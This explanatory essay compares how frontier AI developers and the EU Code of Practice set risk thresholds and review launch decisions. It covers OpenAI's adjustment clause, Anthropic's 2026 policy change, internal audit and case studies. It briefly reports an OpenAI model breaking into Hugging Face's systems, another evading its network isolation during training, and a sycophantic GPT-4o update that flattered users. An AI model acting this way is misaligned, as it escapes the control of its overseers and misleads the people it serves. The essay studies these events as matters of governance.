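Signatories have to explain in advance how they will judge whether each "systemic risk", a large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models, is acceptable. For four of these risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people), they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Developers may also use estimates of risk. They must then justify why a model that meets their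 criteria is acceptable, for each risk and for all the risks together.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin, for three reasons. The model may become more capable after the tests, for instance because users connect it to better tools. The tests may have missed something the model could already do. The safeguards may fail or be bypassed.

Suppose the invented developer had set a limit of 2% a year. Its estimate with the monitoring system is 1%, so it could launch. But if its past estimates had sometimes been too low by a factor of three, a reasonable margin would raise the 1% to 3%, which is over the limit, and it could not launch. The Code gives no figure for the margin or the limit. A developer could choose a high limit and a small margin and still follow the procedure, as long as it could justify both.

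A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it finds that they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must act before it proceeds. Depending on the case, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. These provisions make no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful.

The Code has already influenced what companies set limits on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and a Californian law, has risk tiers for all four of the Code's risks, including harmful manipulation. A year earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main safety framework because it did not fit the company's criteria. OpenAI (2026) called the main framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published the new document in May, so the company now has two sets of limits that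 cover different risks.

### Why AI developers set limits on capability

A military engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from tests and accident records, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. To estimate the chance that someone will use a model to build a biological weapon, a developer would have to know how many people want to, what else they would need, and how likely the police are to stop them. The developer can, however, test before release whether the model gives useful help with the steps involved in building one. Most developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for particular safeguards.

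OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI runs automated tests with cutoff scores chosen beforehand, and an internal group weighs the results with other evidence. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

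OpenAI's thresholds cover only "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The $10 billion incident in the invented example would not qualify. The military standard's threshold for a catastrophic loss is less than a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's. OpenAI has other safety measures for smaller harms, but those harms would not block a launch under this framework. The framework also tracks only harms that are felt immediately or cannot be remedied, so it excludes many that build up slowly.

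Capability is also only one part of risk. A model is less dangerous when a thousand vetted customers use it than when a billion people do. Developers allow for this when they choose safeguards, but without a risk estimate it is hard to know when the safeguards are enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the passages on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

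The thresholds have also proved harder to measure than their designers hoped. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

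Separate thresholds also don't account for the total of several accepted risks. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and accepts a 1% chance of disaster in each of three areas for every model. No single accepted risk exceeds 1%, but if the twelve risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 11%. They are probably not independent, since the same safeguards protect several models. That would make the chance of at least one disaster lower than 11%, but one failed safeguard could then cause several. Either way, somebody has to add up the risks. The EU Code calls for a judgement on overall risk, and Anthropic's regular risk reports have to include one.

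### Six frameworks compared

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' frameworks share several features, including conditions for halting development and some form of oversight. The frameworks differ in those conditions and in who applies them. Developers revise their frameworks often, so the date of each version matters.

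OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. For the other four companies, the comparison below uses texts from 2025: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. The Microsoft document has almost the same name as OpenAI's document for regulators.

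| Developer | What blocks a release | Who recommends and who decides | If a rival proceeds without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical capability without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or a delegate decides; board can reverse | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards on four conditions |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No capability level by itself; executives must judge whether the benefits justify the risks | Internal experts draft; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board and trust must approve some reports | No promise to wait, except in defined situations |
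| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | A corporate governance body approves the safety case | Its February 2025 version made adoption partly dependent on what other developers do |
| Meta (February 2025) | High risk keeps a model inside the company; critical risk stops development | Specialists assess; a leadership team decides | Thresholds count what the model "uniquely" makes possible |
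| xAI (August 2025) | Set failure rates on tests of restricted questions and of honesty | A risk owner for each area | The numerical limits do not depend on rivals |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | High or critical risk that safeguards have not reduced to medium or low | Staff recommend; executive officers or their delegates decide | Assessment counts the ability a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |

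The xAI limits are the easiest for an outsider to check. Before deploying a model, the company aims for it to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Precise limits can still be lenient, since a model that lies 49% of the time on MASK would pass that test. Whether a model meets the limits also depends heavily on which questions the testers ask.

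Google DeepMind's critical capability levels resemble OpenAI's thresholds, but DeepMind asks for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. Meta starts from specific disasters and asks whether a model would give someone the means to cause one. Microsoft asks its executives to weigh the benefits of release against the risk that remains after safeguards.

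In most of the six, the final decision to accept a risk belongs to executives who also answer for the company's commercial results, whereas in the military arrangement someone outside the programme decides on large risks. OpenAI's framework is the most explicit. The chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and can act without the advisory group, whose members the same leadership appoints. A board committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but no decision needs the board's approval beforehand.

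### How OpenAI's limits worked in 2026

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold in August 2026. Under its framework, a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but did not define that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability.

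On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra. It paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet new security requirements. By 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. One reason was a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

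The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The threshold had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, paid for extra monitoring and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. But nobody had written down in advance what refusal rate would be enough, or how much the other safeguards had to block. OpenAI set that standard while preparing the release, which is what advance limits are meant to prevent. Outsiders can see that the safeguards improved but cannot check them against an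 earlier promise.

OpenAI has been changing the framework since then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in development, for requiring written safety documentation before the company continues major training runs. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

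### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, presented the clause as having four conditions:

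- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework adds that it must share information to support this claim.

The clause is in the April 2025 framework, whose categories OpenAI was still using in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported a release under that framework on 5 November. The clause therefore appears to still apply, though the rewrite may change or remove it. OpenAI did not use the clause to justify releasing Astra, because it argued that the safeguards were sufficient.

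However, rivals' behaviour can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what safeguards other developers use, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, so the group could make an allowance for a careless rival in an ordinary review without OpenAI having to announce it.

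### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to make a simpler promise. When it described the October 2024 version of its policy, it restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If a model crossed a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with two lists. One contains measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The other contains much more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, at several thresholds they would probably require security strong enough to stop well-resourced groups from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic supports these recommendations but says in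 the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to wait. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
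| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The two commitments to delay apply when Anthropic is well ahead or when everyone else is careful. The most likely situation is probably neither. If several developers are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic has not promised to wait. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Any company is free to pause, so that freedom is much weaker than a commitment.

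The same policy has a special rule for marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve Anthropic's risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

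As in the military matrix, a more doubtful reason for accepting a risk needs more senior approval. The weak point is that the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so may decide whether marginal risk played a major role. The officer is also one of the two executives who would otherwise approve the report, so they may be deciding whether their own approval is enough. But the board and the trust receive every report, along with the internal feedback on it, and could object.

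### Did Anthropic drop a promise because it became costly?

Critics of the change argue that a promise to pause has value only when pausing would harm the company. If the company withdraws the promise as that harm approaches, they say, the promise never constrained it. *TIME* magazine reported the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge.

The timing gives the critics some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it published the version that removed the old commitments. But it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage by its new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published that report on the same day.

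Anthropic defends its position in the policy by arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe. It says that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research on the newest models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

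The February announcement also gives reasons less related to competitors. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to convince anyone and US politics had turned towards competitiveness. It also expected that one company could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it argues that openly changing the policy was more honest.

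That last argument is a good one. Anthropic had left most of the higher safeguard levels undefined, so it gave up a commitment to meet standards it had not yet written. If a company expects to break a rule, it is better to change the rule openly beforehand than to reinterpret it when the time comes. But this doesn't explain why the replacement had to be so weak for a close race. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to pause for up to two months when a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, and to publish its reasons if it then resumed. A limited pause would put much less of its position at risk.

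Events later in 2026 suggest that a developer can survive short pauses. OpenAI released Astra less than a week after resuming its largest training run. OpenAI stopped again after a model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that training and evaluation of its strongest models halted for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an earlier pause had hurt its competitive position, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to any safety incident. These cases don't show what would happen to a developer that stopped for a year while its rivals continued, and Anthropic's argument is much stronger for a pause of that length.

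### If every developer argued from marginal risk

The argument from marginal risk is that a safeguard on one developer's model may prevent very little harm if criminals can already get the same help from another company's unprotected model. This sounds reasonable when one developer uses it, but we can test it by asking what happens when all developers reason this way.

Suppose four developers have similar models, and an attacker needs only one of the models to cause the $10 billion incident. If all four models have safeguards, the chance of the incident is 1%. If any model lacks them, the chance is 5%, because the attacker will use that one. Three of the models are already available without safeguards. The fourth developer correctly calculates that safeguards on its own model would leave the chance at 5%, so the marginal risk of omitting them is zero.

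But each of the other three can now say the same. Each developer's marginal risk is zero, although together the four have raised the chance from 1% to 5% and the expected harm by $400 million. Each calculation is correct, but none includes the $400 million. If all four had safeguards, the first developer to remove them would have a marginal risk of four percentage points. Every developer except the first to go without safeguards can therefore use this argument, and once all four have removed their safeguards, it gives no developer a reason to restore them.

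The argument is weaker when the danger comes from each model separately. Suppose each of the four models has a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing the damage, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such incident is 14.3% with three models and 18.5% with four. The fourth developer adds more than four percentage points, nearly the five it would add if it were alone. A rival's careless training run does not make a developer's own any safer. So marginal risk is a more plausible defence for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, than for accidents and loss of control. OpenAI's clause applies to all three of the company's tracked areas without making this distinction.

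Accepting risks on the basis of marginal arguments can also raise total risk over time. If each new model adds one percentage point to existing risk, each increase looks small, but ten releases add about ten points. The baseline for each comparison includes the risks that developers accepted earlier with the same argument. Anthropic's rule about acknowledging absolute risk is useful partly because it draws attention to the total.

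OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer protects in a different way. If two developers both followed it, neither could use the other to justify lowering its safeguards, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. A decline would have to start with a developer that does not follow the rule. Once that happens, the others may lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level, so the least careful company still determines how low the rest can go. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase ought to prevent this, but each developer would apply it only to its own change, which may look harmless by itself.

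Anthropic requires senior approval and candour about absolute risk but does not promise to remain safer than the rival it cites. OpenAI makes that promise but lets its chief executive decide. A stricter rule would combine Anthropic's requirements with OpenAI's promise and also require the developer to estimate the total risk if every competitor made the same choice. In the example of the four models, that estimate would be 5%, and the developer could no longer report its contribution as zero.

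Both companies accept that shared rules would work better than any clause of this kind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and government measures that change their incentives. Such rules would also help because developers know little about each other's safeguards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has to make choices such as its training pause without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. OpenAI's clause requires rigorous confirmation, so that ignorance should stop it from lowering its safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires only "what we know" about competitors, so the company could rely on marginal risk with much weaker evidence, provided the board and the trust agreed.

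## Reviewing the decision inside the company

A limit on risk does little unless someone checks whether a launch stays within it. The people running the launch can't do this reliably, because they lose the most if the launch fails the check. Large companies therefore usually have other staff review launch decisions, and many also have auditors who check how well the review works.

### The three lines model

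Companies most commonly divide this work using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, reports that most listed companies have adopted it and that it is particularly popular in finance.

The first line is the people who make and sell the product. They are responsible for its risks as well as its revenue. The second line is specialists such as risk managers, security staff and compliance officers, who help the first line but also monitor it and challenge its choices. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business and reports to the board.

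In the invented example, the product managers and the executive who approves the launch are in the first line. The safety staff who estimated the 5% chance of an incident and proposed the monitoring system are in the second. The safety staff can argue for the system, but the first line decides whether to buy it. An internal auditor would ask how the safety staff arrived at 5%, whether the executive saw the figure, and whether the executive had the authority to accept a risk that large.

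The board needs the third line, internal audit, because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell directors what the directors want to hear. Even an honest chief risk officer, the most senior executive in charge of risk management, can report only what the company's own methods show. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

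The first and second lines are harder to separate at an AI developer. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often evaluate it too, at least during training. For example, a researcher might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measure how often it refuses. That researcher is working in both lines and has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably.

### When management accepts more than the limits allow

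Standard 11.5 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) applies when the head of internal audit concludes that management has accepted a risk above the organisation's "risk appetite or risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk it has said it is willing to take. The standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton's *The Institute of Internal Auditors New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024).

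Suppose the invented developer has set a risk limit of 2% a year, and the executive decides to launch without the monitoring system, which leaves the risk at 5%. The head of internal audit would first hear the executive's reasons and try to agree on a plan. If they could not agree, the head of audit would have to raise the matter with senior management and, if that did not resolve it, with the board, which decides how to deal with management. The auditor has no power to stop the launch and, under the standard, is not responsible for resolving the risk.

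Under the guidance attached to the standard, auditors should also have a procedure for documenting the disagreement. The record should include a description of the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the name of the person responsible for accepting the risk, and the date of the discussion. An investigator would need almost exactly this information to tell a deliberate decision from an oversight.

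Management cannot avoid the rule by leaving the question open. If managers agreed to reduce a risk but have made too little progress, the auditor may conclude that they have accepted it. In the earlier case, where a proposal stayed on the agenda for three months until the launch date, an auditor could have treated the delay as acceptance and started the same process.

The rule has two weaknesses when people outside the company bear most of the harm. First, the auditor compares the risk with the company's own limits, so a developer that set its limit at 10%, or measured only its own losses, could launch with a 5% risk without giving the auditor anything to report under this standard. Second, the standard sets no deadline for reporting. The guidance suggests that the company specify how quickly auditors should report, but if it hasn't, a model could be public before the board hears of the dispute.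 This matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights.

### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett found that, judging from public information, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He argues that these developers need one, mainly because their methods for assessing risk are new and some are probably flawed. Auditors could ask how a developer chooses which dangerous abilities to test for, and whether test results predict what a model does in real use. They could also hire outside specialists to try to break into the developer's systems.

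Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Pausing development is extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They may go through the required steps without seriously considering a pause. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether this is happening.

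Internal audit would give the board a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. He also proposes that employees be able to take concerns to auditors, who don't usually have this role.

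The practical objections are that auditors take up senior researchers' time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, which could have added weeks or months. He replies that a delay may be good for the company as well as for society, since a rushed product can be costly. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

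This reply works for flaws that quickly embarrass the company, but less well for slow harms to outsiders. Schuett partly accepts this and argues that developers will eventually need regulation, which could require internal audit.

Executives can also influence auditors informally, even when the auditors report to the board. Schuett calls staying independent an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function and recommends using outside assessors as well. The third difficulty is that few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and nobody had yet written an audit method for frontier models. An auditor who doesn't understand a test can confirm that someone ran it, but not that it measured the right thing.

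### A proposal for how to build it

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through the main design choices, starting with what the auditors should examine.

| Level of audit | What auditors examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Quickly, as models and attacks change | High |
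| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring, security of the weights, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who may decide, release approvals, escalation and overrides | Slowly | Low |

A decision to decline a mitigation belongs mainly to the governance level, which is also the cheapest to audit, so it is a sensible place for a developer to start. But an auditor who looked only at governance could confirm that the right executive had signed the right form and miss that the form's 5% estimate should have been 15%. Gomez and colleagues also describe an audit that combines all three levels. It costs the most, but it lets auditors notice when the board's understanding of a risk differs from the technical evidence.

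The company must next choose who does the audit. It can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have its head of audit bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option. It gives the company access to rare skills and lets the head of audit restrict the most sensitive material to employees. An entirely external team would look more independent but would increase the risk of leaks.

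Audits also have to keep up with releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer audited once a year would release three or four major models between audits. They recommend different intervals for different subjects, so auditors might review the board's procedures once a year but examine safeguards around the time of each major release.

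The last choice is what the auditors may see. Policies and organisation charts are easy to share, but to check whether the company works as they describe, auditors need incident records, interviews and test results, and sometimes code and system logs. Companies could limit the risk of leaks by letting auditors read the most sensitive material only in a secure environment, or for a fixed period.

The European Union's Code of Practice gives signatories a reason to make these choices. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires them to assign responsibility for checking whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can decide whether its internal auditors do the checking.

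### Evidence that such functions change outcomes

The best evidence on whether strong internal review reduces risk comes from banks, which have had risk officers for decades and went through a severe test in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, based on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They used the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's as a sign of the officer's standing in the company.

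The main measure was tail risk, based on how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. During the crisis, banks that had a higher index beforehand had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared the share returns and return on equity of US banks during the crisis according to whom the chief risk officer reported to. Banks where the officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no such relation to performance, and some had a negative one.

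Together the studies suggest that a risk officer's rank and reporting line matter, but neither study shows that these caused the better results. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make fewer dangerous loans. Suppose that risk officers have no effect on losses, and that in a group of 100 banks, half are cautious and lose 10% in a crisis while the other half are bold and lose 30%. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, banks with a strong officer would still lose 14% on average, compared with 26% for banks without one.

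Growing caution at a bank could lead it both to appoint a stronger risk officer and to reduce its lending risks the following year. Ellul and Yerramilli control for many differences between banks, and a higher risk management index came before the lower risk, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

The outcomes also mainly concern the bank and its shareholders, which is a serious limitation for AI. In the invented example, where the monitoring system costs the company more than it saves, even a fully independent risk officer would advise against buying it if their task was to protect shareholders. To reduce harm to outsiders, the company would have to tell its reviewers to count that harm.

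Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These studies are a reason to expect some benefit at AI developers, but auditors know how to look for fraud in a company's accounts, while a model's dangerous ability may leave no trace until someone tests for it.

### What twelve developers' frameworks provide for

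AI developers publish much less than banks about who reviews their risks, so researchers have had to rely mostly on the developers' safety frameworks. The most detailed rating of these comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

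Each criterion has a checklist, and scores run from 0%, when the framework does not mention the subject, to 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%.

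The three criteria most relevant to internal review are whether the developer has an executive in charge of risk, whether internal auditors examine how it handles AI risk, and whether anyone is responsible for challenging management.

| Developer | Risk officer | Internal audit | Challenge to management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
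| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Amazon, Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

Anthropic scored well on the criterion for having a risk officer because of its Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this role belongs to the first line or the second, because the officer both approves decisions and oversees how the company carries out the policy. OpenAI scored 0% on that criterion, but its Safety Advisory Group earned it 90% on a separate one. OpenAI got only 50% for challenge to management because its leadership can decide without the group.

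These scores describe documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The zeros for Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA mean that their safety frameworks give internal auditors no part in AI risk. The companies almost certainly have auditors, since Gomez and colleagues call internal audit standard among listed companies. xAI, by contrast, did less than it had committed to do when it released its Grok 4 model without a report on the model's test results, which it had promised to share.

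The method also gives companies credit for committing to a procedure, whether or not the procedure is any good. Another limit is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall and second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's scores were generous.

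Ratings also depend on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind ahead because their broader ratings include, for example, safety research. Some scores are already out of date. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Standard 11.5 is hard to apply to these companies because all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and none stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. An auditor cannot easily show that management has exceeded a limit if the company has not set a clear one. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm but not how likely it would have to be for the company to find the risk unacceptable. An auditor there could check that a launch followed the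 procedure, but would have trouble arguing that the remaining risk was too high.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

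OpenAI had to decide whether to launch when its numbers were favourable but some testers had unexplained doubts. It launched, and later called this "the wrong call". In ISO's terms, the decision was only partly informed, because the deciders knew about the doubts but did not know what the risk was, so they could not weigh it against the benefits of release.

The user trial was also a poor check for sycophancy. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so a more sycophantic version could easily do better in it. The results that outweighed the testers' doubts may have looked good partly because of the problem the testers had noticed.

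OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials were positive. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy. The first change matters more for internal review, because testers will always find some faults before anyone has built a test for them. Someone still has to judge which vague concerns justify a delay. A reasonable rule would be to hold the launch for a few days while testers look for examples of the problem they suspect.

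### Meta's chatbots and minors

The dispute over Meta's chatbots is about whether its leadership, including chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, rejected specific controls that staff had proposed. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta released its AI companions, chatbots that play a character, in early 2024. In a court filing that became public on 26 January 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable limits on sexual conversations between the chatbots and children.

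Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes the internal messages that the state relied on. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, and its global head of safety agreed. According to a February message, Zuckerberg also opposed letting adults have such characters, and he thought the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least. He appears to have mostly agreed with his staff on these points.

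Other messages support the state's allegation better. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers of the AI product had refused and said it was Zuckerberg's decision. Staff were also working on romantic chatbots that users under 18 could use.

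Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not get explicit chatbots. The documents in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. The evidence that he personally rejected parental controls is one employee's report of what other managers said. That report may well be accurate, but the kind of record auditors should keep, giving the reason for the refusal and the name of the person responsible, would have settled whether he made the decision.

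In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had finished new parental controls, according to 24tv.ua's *Марк Цукерберг виступав проти захисту дітей у ШІ-чатботах*. It had been working on broader controls since October. The suspension shows that Meta could restrict access, but doesn't explain why it had earlier declined to.

In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the jury found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. It mentions no finding on who rejected the chatbot controls, so the verdict should not be read as proof of the allegation about who did.

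On 6 August, in the second phase of the trial, the judge added a $567 million penalty and ordered new safety measures, including restrictions on AI chatbots. He compared the psychological harm to children with pollution from a factory. The measures apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta has said it will appeal. If the ruling stands, the company will have to put some limits on its chatbots, two and a half years after its own staff asked for controls.

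### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team

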